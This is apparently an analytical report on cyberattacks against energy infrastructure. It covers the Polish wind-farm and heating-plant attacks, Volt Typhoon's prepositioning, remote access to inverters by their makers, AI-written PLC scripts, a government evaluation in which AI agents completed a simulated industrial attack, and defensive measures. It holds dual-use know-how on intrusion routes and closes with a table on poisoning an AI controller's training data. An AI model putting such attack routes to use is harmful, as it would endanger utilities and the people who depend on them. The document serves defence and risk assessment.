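ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* repeats an estimate that the attack affected about 1.2 GW of generating capacity, or 5 per cent of Poland's output. That implies a total of 24 GW, roughly what Poland uses on a winter day. But capacity is what a site can produce in ideal weather. Solar farms would have produced very little on a snowy December morning, so the loss would probably have been well below 1.2 GW.

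Poland belongs to the grid of continental Europe, which under European Commission rules must hold reserves for a sudden loss of 3 GW. Even losing the full 1.2 GW would have used only 40 per cent of those reserves. To reach 3 GW, an intruder would have needed about 75 farms of the same average size, 40 MW, all at full output.

The margin varies by place and day. Reserves in France or Italy can make up missing megawatts in Poland, but they do little for the voltage around a group of farms that has just disconnected, and rising voltage brought down the Spanish grid. The same 30 farms would also matter more to the lines around them on a bright, windy Sunday with low demand. CERT Polska's conclusion covers only the period of the attack. Gawkowski may have known of plans that never became public, but nothing published since supports his claim.

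The threat to heating was probably more serious. Almost half a million customers depended on the large CHP plant during a frost, and a failure there would have been a catastrophe by this report's definition if it had lasted long enough to endanger lives. Some later accounts confuse the threats to heating and electricity. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* states that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. Ormiston (2026), in *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'*, writes that up to half a million could have lost heating, which fits CERT Polska's account of the plant.

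### Who attacked Poland

Investigators agree that the attackers were probably Russian, but they disagree about which service sent them. CERT Polska found that the hijacked servers and routers the intruders connected through largely matched those used in earlier cases by a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra and other companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. The FBI links this group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to online.ua's *Poland accuses Russia of cyberattack on energy facilities*, which relays a Reuters report.

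Security companies pointed to military intelligence instead. ESET found that the intruders used the wiper at the energy company in a way that closely resembled an earlier attack in Ukraine. It attributes the earlier attack to Sandworm with high confidence and the Polish one with medium confidence. Dragos' *ELECTRUM* likewise attributes the Polish attack, with moderate confidence, to the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016.

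CERT Polska also saw the resemblance to Sandworm's tools, but judged it too general to determine whether Sandworm took part. The other wiper didn't help identify the attackers, because a language model wrote its code, and such code shows few of a programmer's habits. If intruders use language models to write more of their tools, investigators will have less evidence of this kind.

The two sides can reason correctly and still disagree, because they weigh different evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that both services are equally likely at the start, that the match in servers is four times as likely if the FSB did it, and that the match in the wiper is twice as likely if the GRU did it. Someone who sees only the servers would put the chance that it was the FSB at 80 per cent, while someone who sees only the wiper would put the chance that it was the GRU at 67 per cent. Both pieces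 of evidence together give odds of four to two for the FSB, a 67 per cent chance.

Both services may have been involved. ESET says other groups could have carried out other parts of the operation, such as providing the access. CERT Polska, however, concluded in January that a single actor was behind all the attacks it had examined. Hijacked servers are weak evidence of a single actor, because groups can pass them on or take them over from each other.

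On 13 July 2026, Britain and the EU's member states sided with CERT Polska and attributed the attack to Centre 16. EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's statement, accuses the centre of sabotage against Polish infrastructure, including CHP plants. These governments may have intercepted messages or informants that no company has, which would make their judgement more reliable than one based on public evidence. Outsiders can't check, because the statements don't include the evidence. They also don't explain the resemblance to Sandworm.

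The sanctions that came with the statements were mostly not aimed at Centre 16. Britain's list names senior GRU officers, and OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* notes that the EU did not add Centre 16 to its list. As of mid-January, Russia had not responded to Poland's accusations, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Accuses Russia of Launching Major Cyberattack on Energy Grid* (2026).

Which service carried out the attack matters little to the owner of a wind farm, since the same open remote access and factory passwords would have let in either one, but it matters more for judging the future threat. Static Tundra was known for spying, and CERT Polska says this is the first destructive attack publicly attributed to it. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google, told Reuters that this would be an escalation. If he is right, access that the group gained years ago in other countries, which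 may have looked like espionage at the time, is more dangerous than its victims assumed. The same concern applies to the Chinese group Volt Typhoon, which has hidden in American infrastructure.

### The British generator of July 2026

Much less is publicly known about an attack in Britain. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirmed in August 2026 that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator", which he did not name. He said the government had briefed the heads of energy companies afterwards and sent out advice, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. His department said the wider energy system was never at risk.

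The remaining details come from press reports. The Sunday Telegraph, citing its own sources, reported that Iranian-linked hackers had shut the plant down for four days in July. ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant* adds that it appears to have been a small gas generator. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power-station operators, so the generator was probably too small to fall under the regulations for large plants. LBC's *UK power generator forced to shut down for four days* calls it the first British generator that foreign hackers have completely shut down, which may be true of the publicly known cases.

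There are reasons to suspect Iran. Britain was letting American aircraft use its bases for what it called defensive operations in the war with Iran, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards had declared such bases legitimate targets. In the same month, attackers interfered with the controllers of more than 30 American water utilities, and investigators believe Iranian-backed groups were responsible. The link would be fairly convincing if the British controllers had shown the same kind of damage.

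Nobody has published a description of the damage, how the attackers got in, or any technical evidence. The government did not name a country in its public statement. The motive and timing would fit a Russian group or a criminal one that wanted Iran to get the blame, or a group that had nothing to do with the war and happened to strike in July. The British case rests on anonymous sources, whereas the French government formally accused an Iranian unit of the refrigeration attack in France and described some of its evidence. There is no indication that AI played any part.

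The shutdown barely affected the grid because other power stations made up for the lost output. If the generator produced 10 MW, which is a guess, four days offline would have meant losing up to 960 megawatt-hours, about 13 times the electricity that Ukrainian customers went without in 2015. Four days is still a long time for the owner, and it isn't clear whether the repair took that long or the staff waited until they were sure the intruders had gone. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Zorz that four days could be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack.

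### Customers affected and hours lost

| Event | Customers who lost supply | Hours lost | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 23 December 2015 | About 225,000 | 1 to 6 | Strong: criminal charges against GRU officers |
| Ukraine, 17 December 2016 | Part of Kyiv, about 200 MW | A little over 1 | Strong: the same charges |
| Ukraine, 8 April 2022 | None, according to officials | 0 | Fairly strong: Ukraine and ESET name Sandworm |
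| Ukraine, 10 October 2022 | Not public | Not public | Fairly strong: Mandiant names Sandworm |
| Poland, 29 December 2025, wind and solar farms | None | 0 | Russia likely, service in dispute |
| Poland, 29 December 2025, large CHP plant | None of almost 500,000 | 0 | Russia likely, service in dispute |
| Poland, 29 December 2025, smaller CHP plant | None of about 50,000 residents | 0 | Not separately established |
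| Britain, July 2026 | None known | 0 for customers, about 96 for the generator | Weak: press sources |

The largest attack with published figures, in 2015, cut power to 225,000 customers for up to six hours, a loss of at most 1.35 million customer-hours. At 2.5 people per customer, that is about 3.4 million person-hours. The Iberian blackout, which involved no intruder, hit nearly 60 million people. If their power was out for an average of only six hours, the loss was 360 million person-hours, about a hundred times as much. Once a grid is close to its limits, a cascade can spread across a country in seconds, whereas an intruder who opens breakers one substation at a time cuts power only to the areas those substations feed.

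It is also hard to make an outage last. Opening a breaker doesn't damage it, so somebody can close it again. A long outage requires broken transformers or turbines, which is why the failed relay component of the 2016 attack is the most worrying part of the record. Russia has caused long outages in Ukraine with drones and missiles instead. In January 2026, Antoniuk reported that they had left millions of people there without power, heating or water in freezing weather. A state that is already at war has less reason to try the same thing with malware. A state that wants to harm a country without open war can't use drones and missiles this way, so the Ukrainian experience may understate the risk elsewhere.

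The record is also short. The table covers six separate operations, and none is known to have caused a long, widespread outage. By the calculation used for the Trane trials, that is still compatible with a 39 per cent chance of such an outage in each attack. The attacks weren't independent or equally ambitious, so the figure only illustrates how little six cases can prove. Some cases are probably missing too, since the Polish turbine stoppage was nearly recorded as a contractor's mistake.

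The better evidence is that reserves covered the missing generation and crews could work the breakers and PLCs themselves. Both conditions can disappear. Ukraine's distributors had staff who could run a substation by hand, and the Polish plant had people on site at seven in the morning who could reload a controller within hours. An owner who leaves a plant unstaffed at night because an AI controller runs it well would face the same attack with no such staff on site.

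## Hidden access, foreign equipment and attackers who use AI

Governments also worry about intruders who enter a utility's network and then do nothing, grid equipment that its foreign maker can access from abroad, and attackers who use AI to write their tools. None of these is publicly known to have caused a blackout yet. In Ukraine and Poland, investigators could start from an opened breaker or a stopped turbine, but here they have to judge what might happen later from the access, tools or equipment they find.

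### Volt Typhoon

In February 2024 American agencies and their allies issued a joint warning, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, about Volt Typhoon, a group they say works for the Chinese state. They had confirmed the group's presence in the office networks of organisations in communications, energy, transport and water, some of them in Guam, a Pacific island with large American bases. The group had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The American agencies concluded "with high confidence" that it had gained and kept this hidden access so that it could disrupt equipment later, a practice called prepositioning.

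The group usually enters through a flaw in an internet-facing router or firewall. After that it rarely uses malware, relying instead on stolen administrator passwords and the tools already on the computers. Security software therefore has little to detect, and the group's activity in the logs looks like an employee's. In some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours. Nothing in the warning indicates that the group used AI.

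The group has reached or come near control systems at a few sites. In one confirmed case, it moved into a control system and was in a position to enter a second. At a water utility, it spent nine months working its way to a server beside the control network. That server held saved connections to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, which the group might have been able to use. CISA describes no case in which the group operated any equipment.

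The best-known victim is the small electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts, which the FBI phoned in November 2023 to warn of an intrusion. Dragos, which the utility had hired to monitor its control network, found that the group had been inside for more than 300 days. Nobody lost power, but the group had copied operating procedures and data on the layout of the local grid. It apparently took no sensitive customer data. Dragos has an interest in publicising the case because it sells this kind of monitoring, but the FBI had warned the utility before Dragos found the intruders.

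### Sabotage or spying

Spies usually want documents and emails, but after stealing passwords Volt Typhoon mostly stayed quiet, looked around and returned later to steal the new ones. At one victim it probably copied the complete password database from three servers over four years. The files it took included diagrams of SCADA systems, relays and switchgear. Many of the victims had few secrets worth stealing. Littleton's water department, for example, had little information that would interest a foreign ministry but a lot that would help someone switch off the water.

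Each part of this argument has a weakness. The group deletes logs, so investigators who find no trace of copied files can't be certain that none were copied. Military planners also collect relay diagrams in case of war, which is still spying even if the war never comes. The group may also use a small utility to reach a larger target, since CISA notes that some of the smaller victims provide critical services to larger organisations or to important places. In Littleton, the group may have just taken whatever it could get from an unprotected device.

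China denies any part in the Volt Typhoon intrusions. In April 2024 its national computer-virus agency claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented its link to the Chinese state. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present interpreted this ambiguous remark as an indirect admission.

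The American agencies have high confidence that the group is preparing access, but they are "concerned about the potential" that it will use that access in a crisis. The first claim seems well supported because the group behaved similarly at many victims, although outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. The second concerns a decision that the Chinese government may not have made. States sometimes keep such access without using it. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. President Trump denied it, and no blackout followed.

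A utility should remove an intruder whether the aim is spying or sabotage, because the same access allows both and, as the Polish attacks suggest, a group's orders can change.

### The operation disrupted in August 2026

Jones (2026) reported on 28 August, in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, that American authorities had broken up a years-long campaign. According to court records, the hackers used compromised internet-connected devices to target important industries and federal agencies, including power companies and the Department of Energy.

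Intruders use hijacked devices of this kind as relays. An intruder who connects through a household's router appears to the utility to have an ordinary domestic address, so blocking foreign connections doesn't help. Volt Typhoon used old home and office routers this way, and the Justice Department had already disrupted that network of routers when the 2024 warning appeared. Removing the relays slows the attackers down and may help identify some of their victims. It doesn't remove anyone already inside a victim's network, and a stolen password still works through another relay.

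The August case is good evidence that someone repeatedly tried to get into power companies, but weaker evidence that they succeeded, since a listed target may have kept the intruders out. Court records also give only the government's side until a defendant responds, which seldom happens in cases against foreign hackers.

### Equipment that its maker can reach

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current of the grid. Many inverters connect to a cloud service run by the manufacturer, so that the owner can check the output on a phone and the manufacturer can install updates. The manufacturer can often use this connection from another country to change how the inverter behaves, with the owner's consent and without any hidden components.

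In November 2024, during a commercial dispute, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message that they were not approved for use there. An American company, Sol-Ark, held the right to sell Deye's products in that market, and the affected units had arrived by other routes. Deye said a built-in authorisation check caused the shutdown. Whether software inside the inverters or a command from abroad disabled them, a Chinese manufacturer's decision switched off privately owned power equipment in the United States.

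Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts who take equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and undocumented cellular radios in some batteries. Such a radio could connect to the outside without passing through the owner's firewall. But the report relied on two anonymous people, who named no manufacturers and gave no numbers. There may be a harmless explanation, because manufacturers sometimes use one circuit board in several products and leave in parts that a particular model doesn't need. Nobody has published a technical examination of the devices or evidence that one of them received a hostile command.

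In March 2025 the security company Forescout disclosed 46 new vulnerabilities in the products of three large solar suppliers, Sungrow and Growatt from China and SMA from Germany. Some could have let an outsider take control of inverters through a supplier's online service. Most of the 46 were in the Chinese products, but they looked like ordinary programming mistakes, and anybody could have exploited them, including an enemy of China.

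| Evidence | Is the capability proven? | Is the intent proven? |
|---|---|---|
| Deye inverters stopped abroad, 2024 | Yes, the maker's software could disable them | Only a commercial motive |
| Undocumented radios, 2025 | No, the claim rests on anonymous sources | No |
| 46 vulnerabilities, 2025 | Yes, researchers demonstrated it, and the suppliers have since issued fixes | No |

The amount of power a supplier can switch off matters more than whether its access is hidden. If the average home inverter delivers 3 kW on a sunny afternoon, a supplier whose cloud service reaches a million of them can switch off 3 GW, the largest sudden loss that continental Europe holds reserves for. That is about 1 per cent of the EU's solar capacity, which exceeds 300 GW. The same command would have almost no effect at night.

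When a supplier runs or retrains an AI controller from its cloud, the owner also needs to know who can install a new model overnight and from which country, whatever the supplier intends today.

### Restrictions on foreign equipment

Some governments have acted on the possibility of misuse alone. A Lithuanian law, in force since May 2025, bars Chinese companies from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kW. Owners can keep the Chinese hardware if they cut the remote connection.

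The United States went further on 26 August 2026, when President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the high-voltage grid. CyberScoop describes the order as a response to fears about Chinese-made equipment. The White House's order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure* (2026), restricts transactions that have a link to a designated foreign entity and that either pose an undue risk, for example of sabotage or "malicious remote action", or otherwise endanger national security. *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying*, a guide by the law firm Stoel Rives, explains that the energy secretary can also impose conditions on installed equipment, so owners may have to change equipment they already have. The Department of Energy has until 24 December 2026 to publish the detailed rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request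 For Information* (2026).

*White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency* (Willrich, 2026) quotes the order as warning of what such equipment "might have", which is not evidence that anyone has found a hidden switch. American officials have had chances to look for one. In 2019 they diverted a large Chinese transformer from its route to a Colorado substation and took it to a national laboratory, but they have never published a finding. They may have found nothing, or they may have reasons to keep a discovery secret.

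The industry's main objection is that the order restricts components by origin. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that companies and other stakeholders welcome the aim of securing the grid but argue that restrictions should depend on what a component does and is capable of. Forescout's research supports them, because one of its three suppliers, SMA, is German, and an exposed German inverter is as useful to an intruder as a Chinese one. Their argument also fits parts such as plain steel power-line supports, which can't receive commands wherever they are made.

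The opposite argument is that nobody can inspect every version of every device's software. An inverter that passes a test in March can get an update in April, so the buyer has to trust the supplier. A government can pressure a supplier under its jurisdiction, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. I find this convincing for equipment that the supplier can update remotely, but much less so for equipment without software or a connection.

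The order may also miss the most worrying case, a million home inverters, because they connect to local distribution. According to King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk‑Power System* (2026), the order's threshold is 69 kilovolts, and it covers inverters for utility-scale plants but not local distribution. Stoel Rives notes that inverters may also come under the American telecommunications regulator's Covered List of equipment considered a security risk, which applies a different standard, so a buyer may have to meet both.

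### The warnings about industrial controllers in 2026

In April 2026 American agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were attacking PLCs made by Rockwell Automation, some of them sold under the Allen-Bradley name. ExecutiveGov reports that some of the hackers had changed controllers' program files and the data on operators' screens. False data can leave staff unable to see what their equipment is doing, as staff at the heating company in Lviv were. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies added controllers from Siemens and Schneider Electric to the warning in July. Nothing in these accounts of the April warning suggests that the hackers used AI.

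NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), issued with four other agencies on 19 August 2026, warns of attacks on a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The attackers look for controllers left reachable from the internet with outdated software or weak passwords. They then use scripts written with AI, disguised as ordinary monitoring programs, that can read and change a controller's memory. Energy is among the industries they target most, and the targeted models include the versions that Siemens makes for safety functions. If a plant uses one of those for its trips, an intruder might reach both the controls and the device that should stop them.

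The agencies judge that the activity is "likely" reconnaissance, meant to develop tools and prepare for later effects. They say disruption could follow but report no case of it. They name no country and give no number of victims. Their main text also doesn't explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated, which makes it harder to judge how much the AI contributed. The claim that somebody is probing these controllers is strong because five agencies back it, but the evidence about who is doing it and how far they have got is much weaker.

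Investigators blame Iranian-backed groups for the July attacks on American water utilities, which hit more than 100 facilities by the Center for AI Safety's count. The attacks caused flooding and drops in water pressure in some places, according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, which retells The Telegraph's reporting. The Center for AI Safety also relays that experts told Axios it was "reasonably likely" that one Iran-backed group was behind the attacks in the United States and Britain, including the one on the small British generator.

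The combined account is less certain than any of the claims in it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that an Iranian group attacked the water utilities, a 60 per cent chance that the same people wrote the Siemens scripts, and a 60 per cent chance that they also stopped the British generator. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 25 per cent. A newspaper reader who has met each claim separately could easily treat the combination as established.

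AI probably matters here mainly because it saves time. Software for communicating with these controllers was already public, so a competent programmer could have written similar scripts without help. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". He also expects disruption to take little effort once the reconnaissance is done.

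An attacker may be able to cause a simple disruption, such as stopping a pump, without knowing the plant, but a more harmful command requires that knowledge. Someone using a script can change a number in a controller's memory without knowing whether it is a boiler temperature or a count of operating hours. The plant's engineering drawings contain that information, which is why Volt Typhoon's interest in diagrams is worth taking seriously. But an attacker who changes an unknown value just to see whether it works may also stop a machine by accident.

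Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes the problem more urgent but doesn't change the lesson, which is to stop giving attackers a path to the critical system. A controller that nobody can reach from the internet is safe from this campaign, even if the attackers' scripts improve.

### AI agents in a simulated plant

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has tested whether an AI agent can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without human help. One of these networks, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system that an attacker has to disrupt in seven steps. In March 2026 the institute reported that the best models it had tested completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. In May it reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all seven in three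 of ten attempts, and stronger models have been released since.

Three successes in ten attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent for the true success rate, so the result shows that a model can do it but gives little indication of how often. The simulation also favoured the attacker. Its builders had put in weaknesses to find, nobody defended the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences for the agent. In a real plant, a wrong command may trip a machine and prompt an engineer to investigate. But many small plants have nobody watching their networks, as the Polish cases showed, so the simulation may be fairly realistic for them.

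The speed of the change is the more useful finding for planning a plant's defences. An owner who concluded in March that AI agents couldn't attack industrial networks on their own would have had to revise that conclusion within about two months, but a new control system may stay in service for 15 years.

### Why access to a network is not yet control of a grid

An intruder in a utility's network must still complete several steps before they can cut off power, and the number of known cases drops quickly with each step. News reports often describe such an intruder as already able to turn off the lights.

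| Step | What stands in the way | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | Updates and strong logins | Volt Typhoon, at many organisations |
| Reach the control network | Separation between the two networks | Volt Typhoon at least once; Ukraine and Poland |
| Operate the equipment | Knowledge of the plant, protection | Ukraine from 2015; a Polish steam turbine |
| Exceed the grid's reserves | The need to hit many sites at once | None known |
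| Keep the power off for days | Repair crews, manual operation, spare parts | None known |

At the third step, the intruder has to find commands that the protection will not block or that do harm despite it. The fourth step is difficult because the N-1 rule already requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one power station, whatever the cause. To do more damage than that, the intruder needs several sites with different equipment, passwords and layouts, all ready at the same moment. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes a senior American energy official who says the number of ways in is growing as the grid expands, though the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach.

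An intruder who takes over a supplier's cloud service, or a government that can give the supplier orders, starts close to the fourth step of this sequence. The supplier can already legitimately command its inverters, which are all alike, and one update can reach every site. This is a good reason to limit what suppliers can do remotely, even though there is less public evidence of hostile intent by suppliers than by Volt Typhoon.

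### The $100 billion attack

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cost the American economy $100 billion. GovAI says this is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyber-attack on a grid has caused so far.

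The comparison is about right. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most 3.4 million person-hours of outage, about 5,000 times less, or about 10,000 times less if the average customer had power back after three hours. The implied cost is about $6 per person-hour. At that rate the Iberian blackout would have cost a little over $2 billion. Spain's employers' association estimated €1.6 billion for Spain alone, so the rate looks reasonable for a short outage.

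In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers disabling 50 of the almost 700 generators in the northeastern United States, causing a blackout of about four days. They put the damage at $243 billion (Fortune, 2015). That is about $61 billion a day, compared with $14 billion in GovAI's scenario, partly because Lloyd's counted indirect losses in later years. On Lloyd's assumptions, an attack could be much smaller than GovAI supposes and still cause $100 billion in damage.

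GovAI considers two ways attackers could cause such an outage. They could damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or start a cascading blackout and then prevent the recovery. It finds that attackers are limited by the need to coordinate different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, rather than by a single technical obstacle that AI might remove.

Suppose an attack needs 50 sites to fail together, as in the Lloyd's scenario, and the attackers' preparation works at each site with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. If they prepare exactly 50 sites, the chance that all of them work is about 0.5 per cent. If they prepare 60, the chance that at least 50 work is about 97 per cent. Unreliable tools are therefore a minor problem for attackers who can prepare ten spare sites. But if each site takes a team three months, 60 sites take 15 years of team time,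 and the intruders have to stay hidden at the first sites until the last are ready.

I expect AI to matter most here, since a developer can run many copies of an agent at once and a state can't train specialists nearly as quickly. GovAI allows for this, but concludes that the grid scenario would be a poor trigger for expensive safety measures, because AI that let less skilled groups organise a $100 billion attack on the grid would probably also create more serious dangers elsewhere. GovAI thinks that the most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, and that the prospect of retaliation deters them outside a war. It is unclear how making an attack easier for them would change the risk.

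Attacks that cause $10 billion of damage look "qualitatively easier" to GovAI and may make a better warning threshold. At the same price per person-hour without power, $10 billion is equivalent to 10 million people losing power for a week, or 70 million for a day.

In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a leading state service wants an attack it can launch quickly in a crisis, large enough to cost billions and shake public confidence but too small to make retaliation certain. The attack removes 3 to 5 GW of demand and cuts off about a million customers, more than four times as many as in Ukraine in 2015. These figures are assumptions in a model and don't predict what any state will do. Causing billions in losses would also be hard. A million customers are about 2.5 million people, and at $6 per person-hour their outage would have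 to last about a week to cost $2.5 billion.

Cooling Tower tests an attack on a single industrial network. A more informative test of this risk would check whether one group of agents can keep hidden access to ten plants at once and act at all of them in the same minute.

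## Keeping intruders out, and running the plant if they get in

Most of the intruders described so far got in through an exposed connection, a stolen login or a default password. An owner can close these routes without knowing which country sent the intruders. This is harder in a plant than in an office, because a heating plant can't restart its controllers on a January evening to install an update.

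CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide published in April with the FBI and three US government departments, adapts zero trust security to such plants. Under zero trust, people and devices must prove their identity and their right to do what they request each time they connect, even if they are already on the network, and defenders plan as if an intruder were inside. CISA calls copying the office version into a plant "neither reasonable nor feasible". Many old controllers can't check a login, and a security measure that locks out an operator in an emergency may cause an accident.

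### Seven defences in order of effect

The order below is based on judgement. *The Future of Electric Power in the United States* (National Academies, 2021) found no simple statistical way to measure how much particular investments improve a grid's resilience.

| Defence | Incident it might have changed | Main cost to a plant that can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every device | ICA's 23 Swedish shops, whose refrigeration was outside the managed network | Slow, careful work, because a scan can crash old devices |
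| No controller reachable from the internet | The refrigeration attacks | Technicians lose their direct connection |
| Separate office and control networks | The Lviv heating attack | Rewiring during planned outages |
| Individual logins with a second proof of identity | The Polish wind farms and the large heating plant | Operators still need a way in during an emergency |
| No factory passwords | The smaller Polish heating plant | A visit to each device |
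| Monitoring of the control network | Littleton, where intruders stayed for more than 300 days | Somebody has to read the alarms |
| Offline copies of controller programs | The smaller Polish heating plant, where copies shortened the stoppage | A new copy after every change |

Some of the cheapest measures are low in the table. A small plant can change its passwords and back up its programs this month, while separating the networks may have to wait until the summer shutdown.

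### Listing devices and closing outside connections

The other measures depend on having a list of devices, though the list alone doesn't stop intruders. Intruders linked to China once entered the office systems of Idaho National Laboratory, which researches nuclear energy for the US government, through an internet-facing application that still had its factory login. Robert Roser, the laboratory's security chief, explains in FedTech's *How Idaho National Laboratory Turned a Cyberattack Into a Zero-Trust Roadmap* (2026) that the laboratory had no list of such applications.

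Plants have the same problem. The Hacker News' *Survey of 100+ Energy Systems Reveals Critical OT Cybersecurity Gaps* (2026) summarises findings by Omicron, a company that sells monitoring equipment, from more than 100 energy installations. Omicron repeatedly found incomplete equipment lists and poorly separated networks, and its staff often found weaknesses within 30 minutes of connecting their equipment. Owners who invite such a company in may not be typical, and the company benefits from alarming results.

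A program can find the devices on an office network by sending a query to each address. In a plant, CISA warns, this can knock an old controller offline, so plants mostly use equipment that listens to existing traffic. Listening misses devices that rarely communicate, so somebody has to look for those on foot. The resulting list of devices should also record how much power or heat each one controls, so it can also serve as the inventory of worst errors described earlier.

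MyJoyOnline's *Beyond firewalls* relays American agencies' advice after the attacks on PLCs in April 2026, some of which caused disruption and financial losses. The agencies told owners to take the controllers off the public internet and route outside access through a controlled gateway. Neither step requires new software on the controller. Technicians can still work remotely through the gateway, though it costs money and needs regular updates.

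The list of outside connections should also include private mobile networks. After the attack on the smaller heating plant, CERT Polska recommended a setting that stops devices on such a network from contacting one another. The plant's owner often can't change this setting, because the distribution company or the phone company runs the network. The owner can still restrict traffic between the mobile device and the plant to a short list of permitted connections.

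### Separate networks and individual logins

Separating networks limits how far an intruder can go after getting past the first defence. Polish distribution companies typically require communication between a wind farm and their control room to cross a serial link, a simple cable connection that carries a narrow set of messages. CERT Polska says this makes it less likely that an intruder at the farm can reach the company's network. The owner of the farm that led intruders to the smaller heating plant had met this requirement, but the requirement did not cover the management page of the mobile router beside the link, and the intruders went through the router instead.

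CISA advises designing each part of the control network to run without the others, so that cutting a connection doesn't stop the plant. Some owners install a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Owners should also keep separate account systems for the office and the plant, so that a stolen office password doesn't work in the plant.

Separation also helps when an owner can't install a security update. CISA discourages updating controllers outside planned maintenance unless an attack is especially likely or would do unusual harm. Until the next planned maintenance, the owner can limit who can connect to the vulnerable device and watch it more closely. Gateways and remote-access equipment need faster updates, since the rest of the plant relies on them.

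For remote work, CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a well-protected computer that every outside user must pass through. It can require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, which old controllers can't do themselves. The large Polish heating plant had jump hosts, but the accounts that led to them needed only a password. For some users, the remote-access system had also stored the jump host's password, so a single password was enough to get through both.

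Contractors need the same checks. T&D World's *The Case for Embedding Cybersecurity in Grid Modernization* cites a 2024 finding that third parties accounted for 45 per cent of breaches in the American energy sector. Software and IT suppliers accounted for 67 per cent of those, or about 30 per cent of all breaches. The figures don't show how many of these breaches reached control systems. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate advises owners to assume that a contractor's laptop is already compromised. He wants every session to go through an intermediary that records it, supplies the password without showing it to the contractor, and lets staff end the session at once.

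Strict logins can delay control room operators when they need to act quickly, for example if a valve sticks and the login code goes to a phone with no signal. CISA therefore accepts shared operator accounts, protected by locked doors, where the equipment allows nothing better. It also recommends emergency accounts that staff can use at any time but that trigger an alert when used. The emergency accounts must work when the internet is down.

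### Passwords, monitoring and copies

Before they attacked the smaller heating plant, the intruders tried twice, three days apart, to log in to its firewall with common account names, and failed both times. The controller they had come through still had its factory password. Most of the work in changing such passwords is travel. At half a day per site, one technician can cover 40 unstaffed sites in about 20 working days. Each site needs a different password, and the owner should keep a paper copy in a safe in case the computer that stores them fails.

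Those failed logins, and a search of the plant's internal network eight days before the attack, could have raised an alarm. Traffic in a control network hardly changes from day to day, so unusual activity stands out more than it would in an office network. CISA describes two detection methods. One learns normal traffic patterns and reports departures from them, and the other compares traffic with a written list of valid behaviour. The first method's learning period has to include every way of running the plant. If a heating plant's monitor learns only from June to August, it will probably raise false alarms at the first frost.

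EPRI warns that intruders increasingly use sessions that have already passed the login check, so the plant needs people who can judge whether a command makes sense. Most office security teams can't tell a routine pump change from a harmful one.

Owners must also decide whether security software may act on its own. At Idaho National Laboratory, the software detected the intruders but could not react, because the laboratory had restricted it after users complained about slow computers. The large Polish heating plant avoided serious damage because its software could block a malicious program. But Dimachkie advises against automatic responses in a control network, since blocking a device might stop a town's clean water. It is sensible to allow automatic blocking on office computers and ordinary workstations, and to send alerts about PLCs to a person who knows the process.

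CISA's list of what to back up for a controller includes its program, its starting values, the list of connected sensors and machines, and the licensed software needed to load them, which should be kept on site. Staff should make a backup before and after each change and test it on a spare controller, or at least compare it with the running program. Some old devices can't produce a complete backup, so the owner needs a spare unit set up in advance.

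### What an AI controller adds to defend

An AI controller needs all seven defences, and it gives an intruder further ways to influence the plant.

| Way in | What an intruder could do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Falsify records so that the next version learns a bad habit | A protected set of trusted records for testing every version |
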